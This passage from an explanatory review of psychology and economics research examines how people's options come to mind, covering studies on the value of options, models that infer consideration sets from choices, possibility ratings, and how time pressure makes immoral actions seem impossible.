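| Third version | 500 | 326 | 0.031 |

The researchers excluded 36 percent of the participants under rules they set before the analysis. They excluded people who did not finish, picked the better month in fewer than 70 percent of the learning trials, named no month in time, failed a comprehension question or admitted to writing things down. Because the pairing was random, the exclusions are unlikely to have created the effect, but the results apply to people who learned the values well.

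The last column is easier to understand as odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. A coefficient of 0.032 means that each extra point multiplies the odds of coming to mind by e^0.032, or 1.033. The most valuable month is 11 points above the least valuable, so its odds are higher by a factor of

e^(11 × 0.032) = e^0.352 ≈ 1.42

If the 1-point month came to mind for half the participants (odds of 1), the 12-point month would have odds of 1.42 and come to mind for about 59 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval for the coefficient, 0.0085 to 0.056, corresponds to odds ratios between 1.10 and 1.85 for these two months. The effect is real but modest, and much smaller than the dinner study seemed to show. Participants may have had stronger preferences among dinners, after a lifetime of meals and two hours of hunger, than among month names after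 132 trials, but some of the difference may come from the dinner study's assumptions.

Value had no detectable effect on the final choice. Among the months that had come to mind, moving up one place in the ranking by third letter multiplied a month's odds of being the answer by about 10. Moving up one place in the ranking by points multiplied the odds by about 1.06, and the confidence interval included 1, which means no effect.

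The third version also tested whether months came to mind more often if people had chosen them more often. Six months were worth 8 points each. The researchers paired three of them mostly with worse months and three mostly with better ones, so people chose the first three about 13 times each and the others about 6 times each. The frequently chosen months did not come to mind significantly more often.

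One weakness remains. People may be more likely to say yes by mistake to a month that they remember as valuable.

### Losses and worst options

The most valuable months also had the biggest numbers, so people may have thought of them because the numbers were striking. Morris and colleagues pooled the three experiments and found that the very worst months also came to mind somewhat more often than the trend predicted. In a follow-up, they therefore gave half the participants months that earned 1 to 12 points and the other half months that lost 1 to 12. People in the losses group should think of the months that lost the fewest points if good value brings months to mind, and the months that lost the most if large numbers do.

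The researchers recruited 2,745 people, stopping when new participants fell below 50 a day, and analysed data from 1,787 of them. Across both groups, better months came to mind more often. In the gains group the coefficient was 0.021, meaning the odds of coming to mind were about 1.26 times as high for the best month as for the worst. In the losses group the coefficient was 0.0038, an odds ratio of about 1.04, and was not significantly different from zero. The difference between the groups was only marginally significant (one-tailed *p* = 0.09).

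Morris and colleagues offer two explanations for the flat result with losses. People may tend to think of both good options and extreme ones, and these tendencies cancel when the extreme options are bad, or only gains may influence what comes to mind. Either explanation would matter for immoral options, because a loss is the closest thing to a punishment in these experiments. Learning that an action has bad consequences would then do little to keep it from coming to mind. Similarly, Kominsky and colleagues found that telling people only what made a tool worse had no significant effect on their first answers.

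The last two studies asked people to look for bad options. In the first, 387 people (after exclusions) imagined that someone had offered to cook them dinner, and named either the meal they would most want or the one they would least want. People looking for a disliked meal were more than six times as likely to report thinking of a liked food as people looking for a liked meal were to report thinking of a disliked one. But if people know more dishes they like than dishes they dislike, liked dishes will come to mind more often by chance, so the result depends on the same base rate as before.

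The second experiment used the months again, six of which always had above-average values and six below-average. Participants learned the values from rewards that varied around each month's average, and then named either the best month or the worst. Good months were more likely to come to mind when participants were looking for the worst month than bad months were when they were looking for the best (coefficient 0.50, odds 1.65 times as high). Morris and colleagues call this result "suggestive but preliminary". It combines two rounds of data. The first, with 135 people, showed a large effect (odds 3.0 times as high), while the second, with 260 people, showed a small one (1.25 times) that was not significant. The researchers collected the second round while piloting a larger study that they later dropped.

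If the effect is real, people cannot simply reverse their search, as a car buyer can by looking for cheap cars instead of expensive ones. Asking for the worst thing the driver could do would then also bring some decent suggestions to mind, and a researcher who counted only the bad answers would miss them.

### Inferring consideration from choices alone

Economists often have records of what people bought but not of what they considered. In *Revealed Attention*, Masatlioglu, Nakajima and Ozbay (2012) point out that buyers may dislike an unpopular product or never notice it, and that a firm needs to know which before it can improve sales. Similarly, drivers may rarely sneak onto a bus because they dislike the idea or because it seldom occurs to them.

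The simplest model comes from Manzini and Mariotti (2014), in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets*. A person ranks all the options and notices each one with a fixed probability, γ. They then take the best option they have noticed. An option *a* therefore wins only if the person notices it and misses every better one on the menu, meaning the set of available options:

P(choose a) = γ(a) × the product of (1 − γ(b)) over every option b on the menu that the person prefers to a

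If the person notices nothing, they fall back on a default, such as staying with the car and missing the flight.

In a hypothetical example, two groups of drivers can take a taxi, call a friend or sneak onto a bus. Group 1 prefers the taxi, then the friend, then sneaking. Group 2 prefers sneaking, then the taxi, then the friend.

| Option | Chance of noticing, group 1 | Chance of noticing, group 2 | Choices with all three available, either group | Choices without taxis, group 1 | Choices without taxis, group 2 |
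|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 0.50 | 0.61 | 50% | – | – |
| Friend | 0.60 | 0.94 | 30% | 60% | 77% |
| Sneaking onto a bus | 0.90 | 0.18 | 18% | 36% | 18% |
| Staying with the car | – | – | 2% | 4% | 5% |

In group 1, 90 percent of drivers think of sneaking, but they do it only when neither of the two options they prefer comes to mind, so they sneak in 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.40 = 18 percent of cases. In group 2, only 18 percent think of sneaking, and all of them do it. With all three options available, the two groups make identical choices. No amount of data from that one menu can show whether drivers seldom think of sneaking or think of it and prefer something else.

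Taking away the taxis separates the groups. In this model, removing an option can affect only the options that rank below it. Sneaking doubles in group 1, where the taxi had been winning over it, and stays at 18 percent in group 2. Manzini and Mariotti use this pattern to recover the whole ranking. They also recover the chance of noticing an option *a* from how often people fall back on the default when only two options are available:

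γ(a) = 1 − √[P(default from {a, b}) × P(default from {a, c}) / P(default from {b, c})]

In group 1, drivers stay with the car 20 percent of the time when they have only the taxi and the friend, 5 percent when they have only the taxi and sneaking, and 4 percent when they have only the friend and sneaking. The formula gives 1 − √(0.20 × 0.05 / 0.04) = 0.50 for the taxi, which is correct.

The method needs a lot of variation in which options are available. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl (2021) note in *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* that the general proof uses choices from every possible menu. Three options make seven possible menus, and ten make 1,023.

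The method also assumes that the chance of noticing an option is the same on every menu. Manzini and Mariotti prove that if this chance can change freely with the menu, any ranking can explain any set of choices in which every option is sometimes chosen. They defend the assumption with evidence that shoppers' chances of considering different brands are nearly independent. It is less clear that the assumption holds for drivers, since a driver in a town without taxis may think harder about buses. Telling drivers that there are no taxis could also bring taxis to mind.

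Even when the assumption holds, γ does not measure how likely an option is to come to mind. Manzini and Mariotti count an option as missed if the person was unaware of it, overlooked it or deliberately avoided it. A driver who thinks of sneaking and refuses to consider it has the same low γ as one who never thinks of it. Manzini and Mariotti add that one cannot tell from choices whether a person failed to notice an option or noticed it but was not in the mood for it. Their test is to see how someone reacts to receiving, by mistake, a better option than the one they chose. A diner served the wrong dish will be pleased if they had overlooked it, but not if they were not in the mood for it.

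Masatlioglu and colleagues make the weaker assumption that removing an option the person had not noticed leaves their consideration set unchanged. Suppose a driver takes the taxi when a taxi, a friend and a bus are available, but takes the bus when the friend is unavailable. Because removing the friend changed the choice, the driver must have noticed the friend and preferred the taxi to the friend. An experimenter can therefore infer that the friend came to mind even though the driver neither chose nor reported that option.

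It is still unclear how much the driver likes the bus. Suppose the driver also chooses the taxi over calling a friend, and calling a friend over the bus. The driver may like the bus best and overlook it whenever calling a friend is possible. Or the driver may like the bus least and overlook the taxi only when the choice is between the taxi and the bus. Both explanations fit all four choices. If the choices had been fully consistent with one ranking, the researchers could have inferred even less, because a driver who notices everything and a driver who notices only the option they take would make the same choices.

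Outside the laboratory, menus vary across shops and markets. *Random Utility Model with Endogenously Assigned Menus* (2026) points out that earlier studies of consideration sets implicitly assume that the menus people face are unrelated to their preferences. This assumption fails when shops stock what their customers like.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl use price changes, so their method works even when the set of products stays the same. If people consider every option, a $100 rise in the price of their current insurance plan should make them as likely to switch as a $100 cut in the price of every rival plan. Inattentive people may react to the price of their own plan, which they see, and ignore the others. The difference between the two responses shows how much they overlook.

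They tested the method on 149 Yale students who made 50 choices each from random subsets of ten goods from the university bookstore, at random prices. The researchers controlled which goods appeared on the screen, so they knew what the students could have considered, but they analysed the 7,450 choices as if they did not. A standard model that assumed everyone considered all ten goods underestimated how much students liked the goods that rarely appeared. For example, when students saw one of these goods beside a reference good at the same price, they were about 1.4 times as likely to choose it as the reference good. The standard model estimated this ratio at 0.24. The new method estimated it at 1.8 or 4.3, depending on the estimation technique, so it correctly showed that students preferred the good but overestimated how strongly. Its estimates of how often each good had appeared were much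 more accurate.

The researchers generated the menus from the model they were testing, so the experiment confirms that the statistics work when the model is true but does not show that people's thoughts follow it. Applying the model to the driver would also require something like a price, such as a fare-dodging fine that varied from town to town.

Choices also don't show whether people thought of an option that they always reject. Manzini and Mariotti assume that people prefer any option they notice to the default, so someone who notices only the option of hijacking a car will do it. But most drivers would rather miss the flight. If every driver thought of hijacking a car and rejected it, their choices would be the same as if none of them had thought of it, and removing the option would not change those choices.

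## Asking whether an action is possible

A researcher can study an option that drivers always refuse by naming it and asking participants whether it is possible, for example whether the driver could hijack the next car. Every participant then has to answer, including those who would never have listed hijacking, and nobody has to admit to having thought of it. The researcher also writes the set of actions and so knows how many of them are wrong, whereas nobody knows how many of the actions open to a real driver are wrong.

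A possibility rating is a judgement of whether an action is possible, given as yes or no or on a scale. The rating describes the action, but the researcher wants to know what comes to mind for someone facing the problem, so the method needs an assumption linking the two.

### From "impossible" to "never came to mind"

The assumption is that people leave out of their consideration sets the actions that they judge impossible. It rests on the view Phillips sets out in TheScienceBreaker, that people facing a problem treat only a few actions as real possibilities from the start. If the same representation guides both the search for options and the answer to "Is it possible?", the ratings reveal the limits of the search. The assumption fits two of the four cells in this table:

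| | Judged possible | Judged impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Comes to mind | Calling a taxi | Hijacking a car, which the driver pictures at once and rules out |
| Does not come to mind | Asking the airport florist for a lift in the delivery van | Flying to the airport by flapping one's arms |

Anyone who reads about the florist's van will agree that the driver could ask, but hardly any driver would think of it. The number of such actions is unlimited. If people would accept 1,000 actions as possible but think of only four, then only four of the 1,000 "yes" answers would identify a member of the consideration set. A "no" can also mislead, because a driver on the way to a parent's deathbed might think of hijacking a car before anything else and still tell a researcher, "No, I couldn't do that."

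Adults who have time to think call almost everything possible except violations of physical law. Shtulman and Phillips (2018), in *Differentiating "could" from "should"*, interviewed 101 students and 80 children aged 3 to 10 about eight everyday problems. In one problem, a girl doesn't want to go to school because she misses her mother. She might lie that the school is closed (immoral), wear her pyjamas to school (unconventional), or persuade her mother to come to all her classes (improbable). The adults said 96 percent of the immoral events could happen in real life and 2 percent were okay to do. If the linking assumption held for these answers, an adult's consideration set would contain nearly every immoral act a researcher could describe. Researchers therefore apply the assumption mainly to answers that people give in a hurry.

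As in the yes-or-no check, the question itself puts the action into the participant's mind. People might then try to imagine how the event could come about, or search memory for something similar that has happened, according to *Denying the possible* (Goulding, Shtulman and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on children. Either search starts after the participant has read the action, so the rating may reflect how well the search went rather than whether the action would have occurred to anyone unprompted. Earlier items can also help the search. Children are more willing to accept that someone could have a pet zebra if they have just heard about a person with a pet elephant. In a study of the driver, reading about car theft first might likewise make the hijacking seem more possible, so researchers need to vary the order of the actions.

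To test the linking assumption directly, researchers could ask one group to list actions for an open problem, then ask another group to rate the same actions. The test would work best with actions that are odd or unlikely but harmless, since people have no reason to leave those off their lists.

### Writing 240 actions

Acierno, Mischel and Phillips (2022), in *Moral judgments reflect default representations of possibility*, wrote 240 actions for this kind of study, 20 for each of 12 situations in which somebody faces a problem. In one situation, Emily has baked a birthday cake for her son's class, and just before serving it she realises that it contains nuts, which one child is allergic to. The 20 actions for each situation are of five kinds, with four of each.

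| Kind of action | Example for Emily | Use in the design |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Serve ice cream instead | Detects people who say no to everything |
| Immoral | Lie that the cake is nut-free | The case of interest |
| Improbable | Discover a nut-free cake in the house | Shows the effect of being unlikely |
| Irrational | Postpone the party for a month | Shows the effect of being a poor solution |
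| Impossible | Zap the nuts from the cake | Detects people who say yes to everything |

The researchers' sense of which actions are immoral or improbable might differ from other people's, so they ran a norming study, in which a separate group rates the materials before anyone uses them. Each of the 240 participants rated the actions in six of the 12 situations on one quality, such as immorality or improbability. Ratings ran from 1 to 5, and participants could also answer "not applicable". Each action received about 27 ratings on each quality.

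People rated the immoral actions as more immoral than every other kind, by at least 2.67 standard deviations. If the ratings follow bell curves, a randomly chosen immoral action would get a higher immorality rating than a randomly chosen action of another kind at least 97 percent of the time. The improbable actions were much less distinct. People rated them only 0.38 standard deviations more improbable than the immoral ones (*p* = 0.07), so a randomly chosen improbable action would get the higher improbability rating about 61 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if there were no difference. People even rated the irrational actions as more improbable than the ones designed to be improbable.

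If people call immoral actions impossible more often than ordinary ones, they may be responding to how unlikely the immoral actions are. The improbable actions are a better comparison because they are about as unlikely as the immoral ones but much less wrong. A researcher can also use each action's improbability rating in the analysis instead of relying on its label.

Some of the improbable actions are worded as things the character cannot decide to do, a problem the norming study could not detect. For example, Emily can look for a nut-free cake, but she cannot decide to discover one. A participant who says that discovering one is not possible may mean that it is not up to Emily, in which case it was never an option for her.

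### When "can't" means "mustn't"

The words that researchers use to ask about possibility also express permission. Goulding and colleagues contrast "You can't fly" with "You can't go in there". The first sentence states a fact, and the second is usually a prohibition. Linguists call the first reading circumstantial (or factual) and the second deontic. On the standard account, "can" has one meaning that speakers apply to different sets of situations. "You can do it" is true if you do it in at least one situation in the set. The factual reading uses the situations that circumstances allow, and the deontic reading uses those that the rules allow.

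Someone who answers "no" to "Could the driver hijack a car?" may therefore be making a moral judgment, while knowing that people do hijack cars. Pabla, Shtulman and Friedman (2025), in *Children's Judgments of Possibility Align With Their Judgments of Actuality*, suspect that adults sometimes answer this way. They point out that when Acierno and colleagues asked adults to reflect before answering, the adults still called immoral actions impossible more than 25 percent of the time.

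A modest amount of misreading could produce that figure. In Shtulman and Phillips's interviews, adults said no to about 4 percent of the immoral events when the question was whether they could happen, and to 98 percent when it was whether they were okay. Let *d* be the share of answers in which people take "possible" to mean "permissible". Then

P(no) = 0.98 × d + 0.04 × (1 − d)

and P(no) reaches 25 percent when *d* is about 0.22. This is only a rough estimate, since the two studies used different actions.

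The gap between 4 and 25 percent may be partly due to how the researchers asked. Shtulman and Phillips told participants that some things in stories can also happen in the real world and others cannot. Participants then practised on four pictures, including a woman sitting on a cloud and a boy eating a plate of lightning, and the researchers corrected any wrong answers. Participants also judged whether other events were okay to do, which may have made it clear that the two questions differed. Acierno and colleagues recruited people online and counted any answer that took at least 1.55 seconds as slow, so some of the 25 percent may be hasty answers.

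Misreading is only one possible explanation. In *The Psychological Representation of Modality*, Knobe argues that the double use of these words reflects something general about human thought, and that both physical and moral considerations affect how people think about possibilities, even when they are not using words like "can". If he is right, people may treat an immoral action as impossible in much the same way as a physically impossible one, and a better question would not remove the effect. Researchers can test this by asking questions that have no deontic reading.

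### Questions that cannot be about permission

One such question is whether an event would require magic. Shtulman and Phillips asked a second group of 74 children and 78 adults this question, using the same stories.

| Share of events judged possible | Children under 6 | Children 6 to 10 | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immoral, "could that happen in real life?" | 53% | 89% | 96% |
| Immoral, "would that take magic?" | 75% | 91% | 96% |
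| Improbable, "could that happen in real life?" | 53% | 79% | 83% |
| Improbable, "would that take magic?" | 72% | 82% | 69% |

Among the youngest children, denials that immoral events were possible fell from 47 to 25 percent with the new question. Different children answered the two questions, but a drop this large suggests that the wording accounts for some of the denials. It does not account for all of them, since these children still said that a quarter of the immoral events would take magic. The new question also has a weakness, because adults said that about a quarter of the improbable events would take "a little magic", presumably as a joke or an exaggeration.

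Pabla and colleagues asked 159 children aged four to seven about 12 events, four of them immoral: cheating in a game, breaking a plate on purpose, ripping up someone's drawing and tripping someone. Half the children heard "In real life, could someone…?" and the other half heard "In real life, has someone ever…?" Anything that has happened is possible, and a question about what has happened is hard to mistake for one about what is allowed. So if children deny that immoral events are possible only because they take "could" to mean "should", they ought to agree that people have cheated in games.

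Across both questions, children under five mostly denied that the immoral events were possible, and children mostly accepted them only from about six years and four months. In a second experiment, 61 children aged five to seven heard that somebody claimed to have done each thing, and judged whether the claim could be true. They accepted about half the claims about immoral events, much as children of the same age had when asked what could happen.

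Pabla and colleagues conclude that one can take children's denials at face value. Their evidence strongly suggests that wording doesn't fully explain the denials, but it is weaker against a partial effect. For immoral events, the odds of a "yes" to "could someone" were 0.61 times the odds of a "yes" to "has someone ever". If half the children said that an immoral event could happen, this ratio implies that about 62 percent would say it had happened. The difference just missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.055), but it is in the direction that misreading would produce.

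It is odd that children deny that anyone has ever cheated in a game, since most of them have probably done it. Pabla and colleagues suggest that a question about people in general may not prompt children to consult their memories, and that "Have you ever…?" might. But a child who answered yes to that question would be confessing, which would bring back the problem that possibility ratings were meant to avoid. The researchers also leave open whether adults would deny that immoral events have happened, so it is less certain that the ambiguity distorts adults' ratings than that it distorts children's.

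### Strange events and strange actions

Researchers can also use entirely different items to ask about possibility and permissibility, so that misreading one question cannot create a match with the other. Shtulman and Tong did this in *Cognitive parallels between moral judgment and modal judgment* (2013), which Shtulman and Phillips summarise. They asked college-educated adults, with no deadline, whether extraordinary events were physically possible, such as teleporting an object to a distant place or bringing an extinct species back to life. They also asked whether extraordinary actions were morally permissible, such as cleaning a toilet with an American flag or replacing a borrowed necklace with an exact copy.

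People who judged more of the events possible also judged more of the actions permissible, even after the researchers controlled for other influences on moral judgement, such as how easily a person feels disgust. People also explained the two kinds of judgement in similar ways. Some looked for a principle that the event or action would violate, while others looked for circumstances in which it could happen or would be acceptable.

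This supports the idea that the two kinds of judgement draw on common ways of thinking, but it is weak evidence for the linking assumption. The correlation is across people, and a general readiness to say yes could contribute to it. It also does not show that anyone finds a particular action impossible because it is wrong. If anything, the explanations suggest that untimed ratings depend on deliberate reasoning. Someone who likes to look for exceptions may call a hijacking possible after some thought, even though it would never have occurred to them if their car had broken down.

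### Scales and control items

When adults judge 96 percent of immoral events possible, yes-or-no answers do little to distinguish one immoral action from another. Scales can pick up finer differences. Shtulman and Phillips first asked whether an event could happen, and if the participant said no, they asked whether it was "sorta impossible" or "very impossible". This gave them three levels, scored 0, 1 and 2, while participants, including preschoolers, chose between only two answers at a time.

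The answer options can change the result. Goulding and colleagues report a study by Khan and Starmans that let children call possible events "likely" or "unlikely". The overall pattern was similar to the one for yes-or-no questions, but older children may have been more willing to accept improbable events as possible. Some children who answer no to a yes-or-no question may therefore mean only that the event won't happen.

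Averages on a scale are also harder to interpret. A mean of 0.5 on the three-level scale could come from a quarter of the participants saying "very impossible" or from half of them saying "sorta impossible", and some participants may say "sorta impossible" to express mild disapproval. Shtulman and Phillips saw something similar when they asked whether events were okay to do. Adults said yes for only 64 percent of the physically impossible events, apparently because some of them disapproved of solutions that dodge the problem, such as Melissa snapping her fingers to make it Saturday. When asked instead whether the character could get punished, adults said no for 95 percent of those events.

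Control items can help estimate how often people misread the question. A study of the driver could include a forbidden action that everybody knows people do, such as parking illegally. Anyone who calls this impossible is almost certainly making a moral judgment. The study could also include an infeasible action that no rule forbids, such as lifting the car with one hand, because people who think the question is about permission might call it possible. If 8 percent of participants deny that the driver could park illegally and 25 percent deny that the driver could hijack a car, the same misreading may account for about a third of the denials about hijacking. The true share is probably higher, since a serious crime is more likely to make people think about what is allowed.

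The simplest remedy is to ask each participant both whether the driver could do an action and whether it would be wrong. Shtulman and Phillips asked only one of these questions about any given event, and they suggest that later studies ask both. Asking both makes it clear that "could" is not about permission. But it also prompts people to reflect, and a person who has just said that hijacking a car is wrong will readily agree that it is possible, whether or not they would have thought of it in the driver's situation.

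## Time pressure and response times

Adults who have time to think judge most immoral actions to be possible. To study people's judgments before they reflect, researchers give some participants about 1.5 seconds to say whether an action is possible and give the others no time limit. The fast answers should show people's default view, and the slower answers should show the view they reach after correcting it.

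On this account, a driver who reads the words "hijack the next car" first thinks that hijacking is out of the question, and a moment later recalls that people do hijack cars. If 50 percent of hurried people and 25 percent of unhurried people call the hijacking impossible, then at least 25 percent of people rule it out at first but would consider it possible with more time.

This inference assumes that a hurried answer is an early stage of the careful one. It fails if the deadline has other effects, such as making people guess, misread the action or say no to be safe. Even if it holds, it covers only the first second or two. A driver stuck beside a road has several minutes, and if hijacking a car comes to mind in the third minute, it still belongs to the consideration set.

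The idea that time pressure reveals a default way of thinking comes partly from research on children, who often deny that immoral events are possible. *Multiple Systems for Modal Cognition*, an early summary of Phillips and Cushman's work, proposed that adults keep a similar way of representing possibilities. Young children are also more inclined than adults to explain natural things by their purpose, and *Means to an end* reports that adults do this more when they have to answer quickly.

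### How researchers run a speeded study

Acierno and colleagues used their 240 actions in a speeded study. Participants read each story, such as the one about Emily's cake, and then answered yes or no to each of its actions. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of two conditions.

| | Hurried condition | Careful condition |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Answer as quickly and accurately as you can | Take your time and reflect |
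| Deadline, counted from when the action appears | 1.55 seconds | None |
| Researchers drop a person whose average answer takes less than | 0.8 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Researchers drop any single answer that takes less than | 0.5 seconds | 0.5 seconds |

Some people answered quickly despite being told to reflect. In the part of the study about moral judgement, the researchers dropped 51 of the 262 people in the careful condition for answering too fast on average, compared with 20 of the 322 in the hurried one. Phillips and Cushman instead made their careful group wait 1.5 seconds before answering, according to Harvard's *Me, steal?*, a news report on their study. A forced wait doesn't ensure that people reflect, since they can decide at once and then wait for the button to work.

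The deadline also has to cover reading. At 240 words a minute, a normal speed for silent reading, "serve ice cream instead" takes 1 second to read, "lie that the cake is nut-free" takes 1.5 seconds, and "discover a nut-free cake in the house" takes 1.75 seconds, which is longer than the deadline. A person reading at this speed has half a second to judge the ice cream and almost no time to judge the lie. People can probably read the options faster than this, because they have just read the story and the options repeat its words. The half-second minimum is also lenient, since at normal speed it is long enough to read only two words.

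Hurried people sometimes miss the deadline. Acierno and colleagues left out these trials, which made up about 4 percent of the trials on possibility. Only the hurried group could miss a deadline, so if both groups had the same number of trials, hurried people missed the deadline on about 8 percent of theirs. Suppose 40 percent of their remaining answers were "impossible". Counting the missed trials would lower that figure to 37 percent if all the missing answers would have been "possible", and raise it to 45 percent if all would have been "impossible". The missing answers therefore matter little when hurry has a large effect, but they could create or hide a small one.

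With a longer deadline, researchers lose fewer answers but risk letting people reflect. In *The effect of fast and slow decision-making on equity–efficiency tradeoffs*, 87 percent of the hurried participants met the deadline on all eight questions and another 11 percent missed it once. But the shorter of the two deadlines was 10 seconds, and people facing it took 7.1 seconds on average. Time pressure had no significant effect on participants' moral judgements, which is unsurprising if they had several seconds to reconsider.

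### Immoral actions under a deadline

The main evidence comes from three studies that Phillips and Cushman reported in *Morality constrains the default representation of what is possible*. The first used 144 events in stories like that of the stranded driver. The events were of the same five kinds that Acierno and colleagues later used. Half the participants had 1.5 seconds to say whether each event was possible, and the other half could deliberate.

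Time pressure made no real difference to how often people called ordinary actions, such as taking a taxi, impossible. But hurried people called immoral actions impossible much more often than people who could deliberate. They also called irrational actions, such as selling the car in exchange for a lift, impossible more often, though the difference was smaller.

Published accounts give different figures for the size of the effect. Phillips writes in TheScienceBreaker that hurried people called immoral and irrational actions impossible almost 40 percent of the time and that people who reflected rarely did. Harvard reports that, for immoral actions alone, the share rose from a quarter to "as many as half" under time pressure. These accounts are compatible. For example, if hurried people called impossible 50 percent of the immoral actions and 28 percent of an equal number of irrational ones,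 the combined figure would be 39 percent.

The result for irrational actions suggests that hurried people react to more than immorality. Selling a car to catch one flight harms nobody else, but it is a terrible way to solve the problem. Hurried people may be reacting to whether an action is sensible, with immorality as one of several reasons it might not be.

### Could, may and ought

In their second study, Phillips and Cushman varied the wording of the question, asking what the person in the story could, might, may or ought to do, among other words. With time to think, people distinguish between these, saying for example that a driver could sneak onto a bus but ought not to. Under time pressure, answers to the different questions became more alike and moved closer to what people said the person ought to do. Inside Science's *Humans Need Time to Realize They Can Do Bad Things* (2017) describes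 people as sorting actions into those worth considering and those ruled out, whichever word was in the question.

People would answer this way if they have a single default set of possibilities that all these words draw on. They would also do so if, when hurried, they ignore the exact question and report whether the action seems like a good idea. Hurry may also make people more likely to read "can" or "may" as asking about permission. If "impossible" is a quick way of saying "bad idea", the stranded driver may well have thought of the hijacking and disliked it.

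Phillips and Cushman's third study tested whether the default also affects judgements that depend on what alternatives a person had, such as whether someone was forced to act as they did. Hurried ratings of what was possible explained these judgements better than careful ratings did. Random answers could not do that, so the hurried ratings must carry information about how people see the actions. However, the careful ratings may have predicted less simply because people who answer carefully call most immoral actions possible, so their ratings differ little from one such action to the next.

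### The replication with a war setting

Watkins and Brandt (2019), in *The moral landscape of war*, repeated the test as a registered report, in which a journal reviews the study plan before the researchers collect data. They found the effect again, and it depended on how immoral the action was (for example, killing a person versus torturing a child). This fits an explanation based on morality, although worse actions also tend to be rarer and more shocking.

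Watkins and Brandt then set the actions in a war, where soldiers may kill enemy combatants but not civilians. If hurried answers follow the rules that apply in the situation, people should find it easier to accept that a soldier could kill a combatant. But the war setting did not change the effect as they expected.

One possible reason is that the default draws on a stored impression of an action, such as "killing is wrong", which people do not have time to adjust, much like the cached values of foods in the dinner study. Another is that civilians who have never been in a war do not readily think of its rules. The two explanations lead to different predictions about whether soldiers would show the same result.

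### Faster and more similar moral judgements

Acierno and colleagues found the same effect on judgments of possibility with their own set of actions and a new group of 192 people. Hurried people called immoral and irrational actions impossible more often, and the effect of speed differed significantly between the five kinds of action.

They also asked 584 people about morality. Each person answered one of five questions about every action: whether it was morally acceptable, whether people ought to allow it, whether others would approve, whether it was okay, or whether the character should go ahead. For each action, the researchers calculated the share of people who said yes to each question. They then correlated these shares across actions for all ten pairs of questions.

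| Average correlation between two moral questions | Slow answers | Fast answers |
|---|---|---|
| All 240 actions | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| The 48 immoral actions | 0.23 | 0.83 |

Acierno and colleagues conclude that people start from a common moral judgement and only later work out what each question means. With reflection, answers diverged most between questions that differed most in meaning, such as those using "acceptable" and "should", which supports this conclusion.

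They also argue that simpler explanations cannot produce this pattern, because random answers would lower the correlations and a general tendency to say no would leave them unchanged. They are right about random answers, but hurry can raise a correlation in other ways. Someone who skims "lie that the cake is nut-free" may take in only "the cake is nut-free" and say yes to any of the five questions. If hurried people skim some immoral actions this way but not others, the actions will differ more from one another on all five questions at once.

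A hypothetical calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that about 50 people answer each question and 10 percent of them approve of a typical immoral action. Chance alone will then move each share up or down by about 4.2 percentage points (one standard deviation). If the underlying differences between actions have a standard deviation *S*, and are the same for all five questions, the expected correlation is

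r = S² / (S² + 4.2²)

This gives 0.23 when *S* is 2.3 points and 0.83 when it is 9.3 points. So the correlation could have risen as it did even if the five questions meant the same to people in both conditions, as long as time pressure made the actions differ more. Comparing how widely the shares vary in the two conditions would help settle this.

Other results connect the moral answers to the possibility answers. Hurried people were more likely to call improbable, irrational and physically impossible actions impermissible, which is odd because an action such as discovering a nut-free cake in the house breaks no rule. Speed had no detectable effect on whether people called immoral actions permissible (*p* = 0.82). Hurried ratings of possibility also correlated more strongly with the five moral judgements when people made those judgements fast (0.68 to 0.80) than when they made them slowly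 (0.53 to 0.71).

People in a hurry therefore call wrong actions impossible and unlikely actions wrong. Acierno and colleagues take this as evidence that quick moral judgements rely on a default sense of what is possible. It could equally mean that judgements of possibility and of wrongness both rely on a quick sense of whether the action is a good solution.

### Guessing

Perhaps people who run out of time simply press a button at random. If *g* is the share of answers that are random, and random answers are "impossible" half the time, then

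P(impossible, hurried) = (1 − g) × P(impossible, careful) + g × 0.5

Suppose that careful people call 25 percent of immoral actions impossible, which is Harvard's figure, and 3 percent of ordinary ones, which is an assumption. If 20 percent of answers are random, these rates rise to 30 percent and about 12 percent. The table also shows a case with more guessing, and one in which people who run out of time always answer "impossible".

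| Kind of action | Careful | 20% random | 60% random | 20% automatic "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3% | 12% | 31% | 22% |
| Immoral | 25% | 30% | 40% | 40% |
| Physically impossible | 97% | 88% | 69% | 98% |

Guessing could raise the rate of "impossible" answers for immoral actions to 40 percent, but hurried people would then also say about a third of the time that a driver could not take a taxi. An automatic "impossible" would raise the rate for ordinary actions nearly as much. Phillips and Cushman found no real change for ordinary actions, so neither kind of guessing explains their result if it affects all actions equally. Acierno and colleagues also point out that a general leaning towards "impossible" conflicts with their finding that hurried people were slightly more willing to call physically impossible actions possible.

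But people may guess more often about some actions than others. They have an answer about the taxi well before the deadline, but may still be undecided about the hijacking when time runs out. If hurried people guessed on 60 percent of immoral actions and never on ordinary ones, the rate would rise from 25 to 40 percent for immoral actions and stay at 3 percent for ordinary ones. An unchanged rate for ordinary actions therefore would not rule out guessing on immoral ones.

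### Drift diffusion and the decision boundary

The drift-diffusion model explains why some decisions take longer than others. Decision Neuro Lab's *The Basic Drift Diffusion Model* gives the example of someone who says yes quickly to chocolate truffles but takes a little longer to say yes to Brussels sprouts, because they have to remember that sprouts are healthy. In the model, a person deciding between two answers collects noisy evidence bit by bit. The running total fluctuates but on average drifts towards one answer, and the person responds when it reaches one of two boundaries, one for each answer.

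Let *v* be the average drift per second towards "possible" and *b* the distance from the starting point to each boundary, in units that set the variance of the noise to 1 per second. The odds of answering "possible" instead of "impossible" are then

P(possible) / P(impossible) = e^(2vb)

People in a hurry settle for less evidence, which the model represents as a smaller *b*. Halving *b* changes the odds of answering "possible" rather than "impossible" to their square root. If careful people call an immoral action possible three times as often as impossible, halving *b* lowers that ratio to 1.7 and raises the share of "impossible" answers from 25 to 37 percent. If the drift for an ordinary action is strong enough that careful people call it impossible only once in a thousand times, the same change raises that share from 0.1 to 3 percent.

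| Kind of action | Careful | Hurried, boundaries half as far away | Hurried, and also starting 30% closer to "impossible" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.1% | 3% | 9% |
| Immoral | 25% | 37% | 52% |
| Physically impossible | 99.9% | 97% | 99% |

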